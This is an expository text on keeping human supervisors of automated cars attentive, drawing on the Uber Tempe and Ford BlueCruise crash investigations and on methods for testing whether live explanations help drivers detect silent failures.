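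The vigilance decrement doesn't explain this crash well, since the show was already playing when the drive began. The NTSB describes the backup driver's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a form of overreliance. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. More frequent breaks can help only a driver who is still trying to watch the road.

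### From two people to one

When the test driver began her training in 2017, Uber's cars carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel.

Uber said the new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

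Uber also removed a safeguard that did not depend on people. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

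### Could a live explanation have saved Herzberg?

We can only infer whether a live explanation would have helped. A silent display would almost certainly have made no difference, because the test driver was looking at her phone. Until 1.5 s before impact, even someone reading it carefully would have seen little cause for alarm, because the software had placed every object outside the car's path. About 3.6 s before impact, the car also planned to slow for a right turn, so a display of its next manoeuvre might have read "Slowing to turn right", which would have been accurate and reassuring.

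A spoken message would have had a better chance of getting the test driver's attention. If a voice had said "Unknown object, left lane" 5.2 s before impact, she would have had nearly 4 s to look up, find Herzberg and brake. But a car that announced every unidentified object outside its path would do so constantly, and she would probably have stopped listening weeks before the crash.

A more selective rule could alert the driver when an object's label keeps switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object", because the software can't reliably identify that object. An alert after the first few changes, at about 3.8 s, would have left around 2.4 s before hard braking had to start, which is barely enough for someone looking at a phone. The car could also have slowed down automatically in response to these changes.

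After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided the crash. It also no longer suppressed braking in emergencies and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

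Owners who supervise their own cars have no employer to check on them, so the cars have to monitor them. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The table is based on NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

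| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph, limit 70 | 72.4 mph, limit 45 in a work zone |
| Last recorded alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Likely distraction | Directions on the centre screen | A phone held in the line of sight |
| Time on the road ahead in the last 5 s, according to the camera | At most 0.4 s | All 5 s |
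| Camera system's assessment | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. At 29 s and again at 8 s before the crash, an alert with a chime told him to look at the road. In the last 5 s, he looked back and forth between the centre screen and the windscreen. Each glance at the screen lasted 1 to 1.6 s, while his three glances at the road totalled no more than 0.4 s. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

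The camera system classified the driver as attentive because it only measured unbroken distraction. It gave an alert after 5 s of looking away, but a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could in principle keep looking away for 4.8 s and back for 0.2 s without triggering an alert, with eyes on the road for 4% of the drive. At 74.7 mph, the car travels 160 m in 4.8 s.

In Philadelphia, the camera system had a different limitation. It could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in the same line of sight. An image taken 2 s before the crash shows the driver facing forward and holding a dark object above the steering wheel. She had also been drinking, and the system wasn't designed to detect impairment. She might therefore have crashed in an ordinary car, which makes her case weaker evidence about the effects of automation.

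Besides the drivers' overreliance, the NTSB found limits in the cars themselves. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that it has never detected moving, because Ford worried that it would brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not state this limit. Automatic emergency braking could still respond at that speed, but only if the camera and radar together detected the vehicle with the highest level of confidence, which Ford did not expect in such conditions.

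Ford said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford's claim about defects is compatible with the criticism, because the camera system worked as designed and that design let both drivers look away.

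### What an explanation could have told the two Ford drivers

Data from the Philadelphia car show that a driver relying on a display of detected objects would have seen an empty lane until it was too late. Hard braking would have had to start about 2.3 s before impact. Two seconds before impact, the car registered a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and well to the right. From 1.6 to 0.6 s before impact, it registered no vehicle, although a stationary car was about 50 m away at the start of that period and 20 m away at the end. It registered that car only in the last 0.4 s. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data.

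A read-out of objects would therefore probably not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. Two other messages might have been more useful, though this is also an inference.

The first 45 mph sign stood 5,217 feet before the crash site, or about 49 s away at the Ford's speed. If the camera read it, the car could have announced "Limit 45, travelling at 72" well before the crash. A drunk driver with a phone probably would not have responded. Limiting the speed automatically would have been more dependable, and the NTSB lists Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise among the causes.

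The other message would state the 65 mph limit on responding to stopped vehicles. A spoken reminder when a driver switches on hands-free mode could correct a false belief about what the car will do. Drivers would soon stop noticing a permanent notice. Ford could also restrict hands-free driving to 65 mph so that drivers wouldn't have to remember the limit.

For the San Antonio driver, the best place for a warning was the screen he was already looking at. After several glances in quick succession, the car could have replaced the map with "Look at the road" and read the next direction aloud. To do this, the car would need to track more accurately where the driver has been looking, but it would not need to detect the stopped car ahead.

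### Measuring attention with a camera

A better measure adds up short glances away from the road. AttenD, an algorithm developed by the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, tracks a reserve of attention that shrinks while the driver looks away and refills while they look at the road. In a simplified version, the reserve starts at 2 seconds and falls by one second for each second the driver looks away.

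Suppose a driver looks at a screen for 1.6 s, at the road for 0.2 s, and at the screen again. The reserve falls to 0.4 s, recovers to 0.6 s, and runs out after another 0.6 s, so the car gives an alert 2.4 s after the first glance began. Ford's timer would have reset when the driver glanced at the road. The drawback is more alerts during legitimate glances, so the algorithm has to allow for glances at the mirrors and speedometer.

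The NTSB has recommended that Ford detect when short distractions add up, distinguish glances at the road from glances at objects held in front of the road, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away.

Drivers can also adapt to a monitor. In a month-long study of Tesla drivers that IIHS published in 2024, drivers learned to respond quickly to attention reminders but did more things unrelated to driving between reminders. Even a perfect camera measures only where the driver's eyes point. Most of the drivers who crashed in the experiments by Victor and colleagues would not have triggered an alert from such a camera.

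Uber's main problem with monitoring test drivers was that supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 test drivers who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed video of the driver involved.

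Uber later installed a system that sounds a chime when the test driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system would very likely have detected the Tempe driver's inattention long before the crash, since one of her earlier glances away lasted 26.5 s. Carmakers can't supervise owners this way without raising serious privacy objections, but a car can switch off hands-free mode for the rest of a trip after repeated alerts.

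### Breaks, second crew members and spoken hazard calls

At the time of the crash, Uber let test drivers drive for up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours. It later reduced this to 4 hours of driving per shift, with a break after 2. These limits should reduce fatigue, but attention can fade within the first half hour. A crew of two could swap seats about every 30 minutes, if both are trained to drive and they stop the car first.

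The benefit of a second person is easy to overestimate, because two people on the same boring drive may lose attention at the same time, and each may assume that the other is watching. If each person misses one hazard in ten and their lapses are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. If the second person misses half of what the first one misses, both miss one in twenty.

The person in the passenger seat has no pedals, so they have to say "Brake!" and wait for the driver to react. That can easily take two seconds, which is too long if a pedestrian has gone unnoticed. In Tempe, a second person might have helped most much earlier, by discouraging the driver from watching television. However, in Uber's original two-person crews, the second person spent much of the time on a laptop. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back two-person crews and made the second person responsible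 for monitoring the road as well as recording events.

A crew can also name hazards aloud, such as "cyclist on the right" or "light turning amber". This gives the driver a reason to search the road and lets the other person notice when the calls stop. Japanese train drivers similarly point at signals and say what they show. In a 1994 laboratory test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, pointing and calling cut errors in a simple button-pressing task from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 actions. This is encouraging, but the task was short and required frequent actions, unlike hours of watching a car that rarely needs help.

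Conversation with the car may also help keep a backup driver attentive. Feng cites test-track research in which it changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It remains unclear whether they also took over better. A driver might say "I'm ready" just to get back to a film, without understanding the road ahead.

### Choosing and training test drivers

SAE J3018, SAE International's guidance for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads, recommends training test drivers in stages before they work in traffic. AVSC published guidance in 2019 on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Both documents are voluntary. They describe what the industry considers good practice, but they aren't evidence that drivers who follow it catch more faults.

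California has binding rules for test drivers. Before the revision the state proposed in 2025, a driver could have no more than one violation point from the previous three years and no drunk-driving conviction from the previous ten. Drivers also had to complete a training programme that covered the technology's limits, and during tests they had to watch the car and be able to take over immediately. Uber was less strict about minor offences and accepted applicants with up to three in three years.

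The driver in the Tempe crash had completed at least three weeks of training, as Uber required. The course included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, some of them away from crosswalks. Uber taught its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB ruled out a lack of driving experience or knowledge of the system as a factor. Uber had given her a performance award for late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

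Therefore, neither good training nor a phone ban that supervisors seldom enforced ensured good monitoring. A developer should check what drivers do on ordinary night shifts several months after the course. Useful measures include how often they look away for more than 2 s, whether their foot is near the brake at crossings, and how many of the software's known errors they report.

### When a display takes eyes off the road

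A display of live explanations can itself distract a backup driver. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a driving simulator. A 10-inch tablet showed them the type of road, the speed limit, events ahead such as roadworks, and whether the car's awareness of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. Participants had no films or games. They concentrated on the road when they drove manually, but looked at the tablet for long periods when the car drove.

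The simulated car was at Level 3, but participants were supposed to stay focused on the driving even while the car drove itself. They all had the tablet, so the experiment can't show how much they would have watched the road without it. Cai and colleagues also cite a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers kept 75.4% of their gaze on the road when driving manually and 41.2% when the car was driving. People watch the road less when the car is driving even without an interesting screen, and a screen gives them something else to look at.

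A designer can estimate how long a glance at the display may safely last. If T is the time budget for a fault and R is the time the driver needs to respond once they look up, the longest safe glance is:

G = T − R

If a fault leaves 10 s to respond, a driver who needs 2.5 s can look away for 7.5 s. A car approaching stopped traffic at 100 km/h leaves the driver only 2.6 s, so the same driver can look away for just 0.1 s, and reading even a short message takes about 1.5 s. The car should therefore hold back written messages near junctions, crossings and queues. If a message concerns that place, the car should speak it instead.

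A display is most likely to keep a driver attentive when it prompts them to look back at the road, as the message about merging behind a white van does. A moving map of detected objects encourages the driver to keep watching the display, because something on it is always changing. The map may also look so much like the road that the driver feels they have checked the road itself. For a backup driver, the display could stay nearly blank until the vehicle's plan changes.

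Recording faults gives test drivers another reason to look down. While the car was moving, Uber's tablet accepted only reports that took one or two touches. A steering-wheel button that saves the last 30 seconds of data would take even less attention, and the driver could explain the problem by voice or after parking.

To check that a backup driver is watching the road, a second crew member could ask about something outside, such as whether anyone was waiting at the last crossing, once the car is safely past it. A developer could instead borrow a method from airports, which keep security staff alert by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The test car's display would occasionally show a false speed limit, without changing the car's speed, to see whether the driver reports it. This would be a worse test, because drivers would soon learn to pass it by watching the screen.

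## Testing whether explanations improve detection and intervention

To find out whether live explanations help people monitor an automated car better, researchers have to compare people who get explanations with people who don't, in a car that sometimes makes mistakes. Very few researchers have done this. Putting a false speed limit on a test driver's screen shows only whether the driver reads the screen.

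### What studies measure

| Outcome | Usual measure | Value as evidence about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Questionnaire | None by itself, because people can trust a faulty car |
| Comfort | Questionnaire, or a button for unease | None by itself |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the scene, self-ratings, eye tracking | Indirect, because people can know what is happening and still not act |
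| Detection of faults | Whether people report or react to a fault | Direct, but the drive has to include faults |
| Correct intervention | Whether they use a suitable control in time | The most direct |
| Needless intervention | How often they intervene when the car is driving properly | Shows what the monitoring costs |

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, good situation awareness helped drivers respond faster, but how well they took over depended more on their spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A display could therefore improve awareness and still make takeovers worse if reading it uses up that capacity.

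Passengers' feelings also predict their actions poorly. When Omeiza and colleagues gave passengers a button to press whenever they felt uneasy, the more anxious passengers pressed it more often, but the correlation was only 0.31, so anxiety accounted for about a tenth of the variation in presses. The wish to take over did not correlate significantly with presses.

### Why a rise in trust is not evidence of better monitoring

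People who trust a car more have less reason to check it, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that high trust in automation might reduce attention and situation awareness. A display that raises trust makes the journey more pleasant in a reliable car, but it also makes riders more likely to miss a fault that gives no warning.

Trust and performance can also change separately. In two experiments outside driving, people decided whether to follow a computer's advice, with more or less information about the reasons for it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more information made people's decisions more accurate and also raised their trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more information cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 s but did not change trust, which depended on how reliable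 the advice was. Measuring only trust would have missed the faster decisions.

These results still favour the monitoring proposal. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of similar research, also supports it and predicts that people who supervise a system will perform better when they can see the information behind its decisions. But even the faster decisions took 13.5 s, which is longer than people in a car usually have to respond.

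People who don't notice a silent failure may keep trusting the vehicle, so a high trust rating after a faulty drive could just mean that they missed the fault. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, 38 people each experienced two failures in a simulated automated car, and their trust fell more after the more explicit one. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) also found that automation errors reduced trust.

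Some displays that improve trust also increase mental workload. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite research by Avetisyan and colleagues in which explaining what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the highest trust but also more mental workload. *Automation Transparency* reports that Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display of uncertainty also significantly increased workload.

### Wrong explanations of correct driving

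One large experiment on wrong explanations measured only what people thought. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated videos, 10 to 30 s long, of an automated car. Every participant watched nine scenes in three versions, which differed only in the explanation that the car spoke and displayed on the dashboard.

In a scene where the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." One false version gave the wrong reason by calling the pedestrian a cyclist. The other, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," also gave the wrong action.

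| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rather take control | 64% | 76% | 84% |

The participants' loss of confidence seems reasonable, though it surprised the researchers because the car drove equally well each time. A car that says it is merging when it is braking may have something wrong with it, and most of the unsafe Alpamayo plans that Yu and colleagues checked came with a faulty or mismatched explanation.

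Kaufman and colleagues suggest that separate indicators for the explanations and the driving could reassure riders that the car can still drive when an explanation is wrong, but add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Separate indicators would be a bad idea for monitoring, since they would teach people to ignore one of the few visible signs of a fault.

The experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch malfunctions, because the car was supposed to drive correctly in every scene. Any wish to take control was therefore unnecessary. Even when the explanation was correct, people wanted to take control in 64% of responses, although many of the scenes were alarming and nobody had to touch a wheel.

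In three of the 27 scenes, the car broke the speed limit, crossed the centre line in a turn or failed to yield properly, so the researchers dropped them from the analysis. That was right for their question, but a study of monitoring would have started with them.

Two other findings are discouraging for monitoring. False statements that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points, but they did not significantly change how many people wanted to take control, perhaps because so many already did. When two scenes seemed equally dangerous, people were more willing to rely on the car in the one that looked harder to drive, even though hard scenes may well be where the software is most likely to fail.

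It is also unclear how many people would notice a false explanation on an ordinary ride. In work by Cabitza and colleagues, non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Kaufman and colleagues, who cite this work, expect driving to be different because most people know what a pedestrian looks like. Their participants clearly did notice false explanations, but they had seen the same scene with other explanations and had to rate the explanation after every video.

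*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), a smaller study, used videos of minor accidents involving automated cars. Errors in the cars' computer vision affected how likely and how dangerous viewers thought an accident was. Yet viewers whose video stopped 0.4 s before the accident, when it would have been far too late to brake, rated the risk at 4.01 on average, not far below the 4.61 they gave after seeing it happen.

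### Experiments with silent failures

Most research on explanations has addressed questions other than whether they improve detection and intervention. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 articles on explanations for drivers and passengers, focusing on trust, acceptance and situation awareness, and called for real-world validation. There seems to be no meta-analysis of whether live explanations help people catch silent failures, and there are probably too few experiments for one.

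In the closest experiment, reported in *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 48 people in a driving simulator whose automation sometimes failed without a takeover request. A windshield display showed what the system had detected, what it planned to do, or both. The researchers also varied whether it was day or night and whether the hazard was visible.

The displays improved takeovers, apparently by improving situation awareness. Showing what the car had detected helped awareness most, while showing its plan did more to match drivers' trust to the car's abilities. This is the best evidence so far that live explanations can help a supervising driver handle a silent failure. It also counts somewhat against relying mainly on announcements of the car's plan, at least for drivers who can see the display against the road.

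But the evidence that the displays work by improving situation awareness is weaker than the evidence that they have an effect. The researchers could decide which display each person saw, but not how aware each person became. Good drivers may be both more aware and quicker to take over, whatever the display shows.

The participants also drove under several conditions, so they presumably met several failures within a short time, which makes people more watchful. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) linked automation errors to greater alertness and found better situation awareness in people who had seen material about the risks.

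Two other simulator experiments concern silent failures and are useful models for a test. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The researchers used a wide range of these times, partly because people get better at handling the same few failures with repetition.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a car overtakes other vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. It fails to detect a motorcyclist and will hit them unless the participant intervenes. A second motorcyclist rides nearby but is in no danger of a collision. Including the second motorcyclist is useful in a monitoring test because someone who grabs the wheel whenever they see a motorcycle will also do so for the harmless one.

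### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to recognise a fault from a general readiness to react. When the car is malfunctioning, intervening is a hit and failing to intervene is a miss. When the car is driving properly, intervening is a false alarm and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well someone tells malfunctions from normal driving:

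d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. Someone who intervenes equally often whether or not anything is wrong has a d′ of 0. These invented results show why a researcher needs both rates:

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
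|---|---|---|---|
| Road view alone | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Display that makes people nervous | 80% | 21% | 1.6 |
| Display that reassures people | 31% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| Display that reveals the fault | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

Only the display that reveals the fault helps people tell a malfunction from normal driving. Researchers who counted only hits would rate the nervous display just as highly. If they counted only needless interventions, or measured trust, they would probably choose the reassuring display, which makes people miss more than two thirds of the malfunctions.

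To calculate d′ for a real drive, researchers have to define in advance what counts as an opportunity for a false alarm, for example every junction, lane change and change of speed limit. Otherwise they could make the false alarm rate look as small as they like by dividing the drive into more pieces.

### One malfunction in 10,000 decisions

Even a sensitive monitor makes mostly needless interventions if malfunctions are rare. Suppose a car makes 10,000 decisions, one of which is a malfunction, and the person on board detects 80% of malfunctions and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct decisions. Their d′ is about 3.2, better than any condition in the table above, but they would raise about 100 false alarms and detect at most one malfunction.

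- Expected correct interventions: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- Expected needless interventions: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

So only about one intervention in 126 is correct. If the car makes a decision every 10 s, the person intervenes needlessly about once every 17 minutes.

Under the earlier rule for weighing harms, these interventions reduce harm overall only if catching a malfunction prevents at least 125 times as much harm as a needless intervention causes. That might be true when an owner taps the brake on an empty road, but it is very unlikely when a passenger's button stops the car on a motorway.

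Intervening less readily doesn't solve the problem. If the person cut needless interventions from 100 to 0.8 without getting any better at telling malfunctions from normal driving, the share of malfunctions they catch would fall from 80% to about 27%.

Suppose ten malfunctions occur in 100,000 decisions. A display that raises the hit rate from 80% to 90% helps people catch one more malfunction. If it also raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, it causes about 100 more needless interventions. Such a small increase in the false alarm rate would be hard to detect in an experiment with a few dozen people.

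Real people would not judge 10,000 decisions independently, and most would soon learn which of the car's behaviors are harmless. A false alarm rate of 1% may therefore be too high for a regular user. But a malfunction rate of one in 10,000 decisions is far too high for a robotaxi on the road, and a lower rate would reduce the proportion of correct interventions even further.

### Multiplying the conditions

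For an explanation to prevent harm, several things have to go right in turn. Suppose that, for some type of malfunction:

- the explanation shows the fault in 50% of cases
- the person is paying attention in 60% of those
- they recognise the fault in 80% of the cases where they are paying attention
- they use a suitable control in time in 70% of the cases they recognise

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.17

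With these invented figures, the explanation leads to a successful intervention in about 17% of malfunctions, although none of the individual figures looks terrible. A developer can still use the calculation to decide what to improve. The result would rise only to 21% if everyone recognised every fault they saw, but it would double to 34% if the explanation always showed the fault.

Each percentage has to be calculated from the cases that passed the previous step. For instance, recognition may be much higher among people whom an experimenter has told to watch the screen than among people who happen to glance at it.

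The 17% is also larger than the benefit of the explanation, because people would have caught some of these malfunctions anyway. Suppose they catch 40% by looking at the road. If the two ways of catching a fault were independent, people would catch 50% with both, so the explanation would add only 10 percentage points. It would add less if most faults that show on the display are also obvious outside, and it could do harm if reading the display makes people miss what is on the road.

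### An acceptance test

A developer who wants to rely on live explanations needs a test that the display could fail. It should compare three groups:

- People with only the road view and an ordinary dashboard.
- People who also get a simple warning, such as a tone and the words "Check the road".
- People who get the live explanation.

The simple warning should sound whenever the explanation would have changed, whether or not the car is malfunctioning, because a silent failure triggers no alarm. If the warning works as well as the explanation, people benefited from being told to look up, and the developer could use the warning alone.

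Each person should be in only one group, because practice can distort the comparison when the same people try every display. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* used separate groups, showing information about the system's uncertainty to some participants but not others. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* lists practice effects among its limitations, because participants experienced the different versions in a fixed order.

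The silent failure should come after a long, uneventful drive, since attention fades. Forty-five minutes is a reasonable minimum for a supervising owner. The failure should come at a different time for each person. *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* varied whether failures came early or late in the journey, and doing the same here would also show how much attention had faded. Each participant should have only one dangerous failure, because after that they know what the experiment is testing.

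Before the failure, the drive should include odd but harmless events, such as a cautious stop at a blind junction, to measure needless interventions. Some explanations should also be false:

| Driving | Explanation | Right response | What a wrong response measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Leave the car alone | Ordinary needless intervention |
| Correct | False | Leave the car alone, though checking the road is sensible | Needless intervention caused by the explanation |
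| Faulty | Reveals the fault | Intervene | Failure to notice, understand or act |
| Faulty | False but reassuring | Intervene | Overreliance on the explanation |

The most important row pairs faulty driving with a reassuring explanation. It is also the easiest to leave out, because it makes the display look bad. The experimenter also has to make sure that participants receive the false messages. In the in-vehicle agent study, one version of the agent gave more information only when drivers asked for it, so drivers who didn't ask heard less of the false information.

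The participants should resemble the people who will use the car. Kaufman and colleagues recruited partly from a student pool, and their participants' average age was 23.6. Liang and colleagues accepted only people who could drive without glasses, presumably because of their eye-tracking equipment. This restriction is understandable in a laboratory, but a test of whether people notice things on the road has to include people who need glasses. Test drivers, owners and passengers also need separate tests, each with the training and vehicle controls they would have in practice.

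An intervention counts as correct only if it comes within the time budget and creates no new danger. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of their 513 takeovers because drivers had taken control before the request or forgotten to press a button. In a test of silent failures, however, taking over before any request is the behavior the researcher wants to detect.

### How many people the test needs

A few successes prove very little. Suppose people really miss 5% of malfunctions. The chance that they catch n in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59:

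0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

A developer needs to test 59 faults without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. With one miss, the number rises to 93. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 299 faults without a miss.

If each person faces one fault, testing 59 faults takes 59 people, and that covers only one type of fault with one display. Giving six people ten faults each would not be an adequate substitute, because one attentive person could account for ten of the successes. Even if all 48 people in Wang and colleagues' experiment had faced one fault each and caught it, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 6%.

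The test is also hard to pass. Even if people missed only 2% of faults, they would have about a 30% chance of getting through 59 without a miss. A high miss rate would show up quickly. If people missed 28% of faults, the proportion who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiments, the first miss would come after three or four participants on average.

Comparing the groups takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 93 people in each of the three groups, or 279 in total. This is more than most of the simulator studies had, but not unreasonable for a company that wants to put the display in thousands of cars.

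Needless interventions are harder to rule out. If 93 people each drive for 90 minutes, they provide about 140 hours of driving. Even if none of them intervenes needlessly, the true rate could still be as high as one needless intervention every 47 hours. A developer would have to monitor the first cars on the road to find out whether the rate is that high.

### What simulators cannot show

Many simulators don't move, so people can't feel the car brake, swerve or speed up. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own static simulator. This could make explanations look more useful than they would be in a real car. In the speed-sign case, a real driver would feel the car speed up, but a person in a static simulator has only the picture, the sound and the display.

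Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so some participants may let the car carry on to see what happens. Others may press the stop button more readily because a needless stop has no consequences. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, so they are less likely to fall asleep, drink or pick up a phone than they would be on a real trip. An hour in a laboratory also can't reproduce the effect of owning a car for a year without seeing it make a serious mistake.

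A simulator experiment also can't measure how often the explanation would reveal a real fault. The experimenter usually writes both the malfunction and the message, and so assumes the answer to the first step in the calculation above. Omeiza and colleagues, for example, edited their explanations to contain a chosen number of errors.

A developer can test whether explanations reveal malfunctions without recruiting participants. They can replay sensor data recorded during real malfunctions through the car's software and count how often the explanation shows that something is wrong. If it does so in only 10 of 100 cases, there is little point in running a simulator study.

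When testing people's responses, a test track adds real motion and some real fear that a simulator lacks. The developer can use soft dummy targets and a safety driver with a second brake. On public roads, researchers can't safely create dangerous malfunctions, but they can have the car take a wrong turn or announce a lane change it won't make, and see who notices. These tests are slower and more expensive than simulator tests, and people who notice a wrong turn may still miss a pedestrian.
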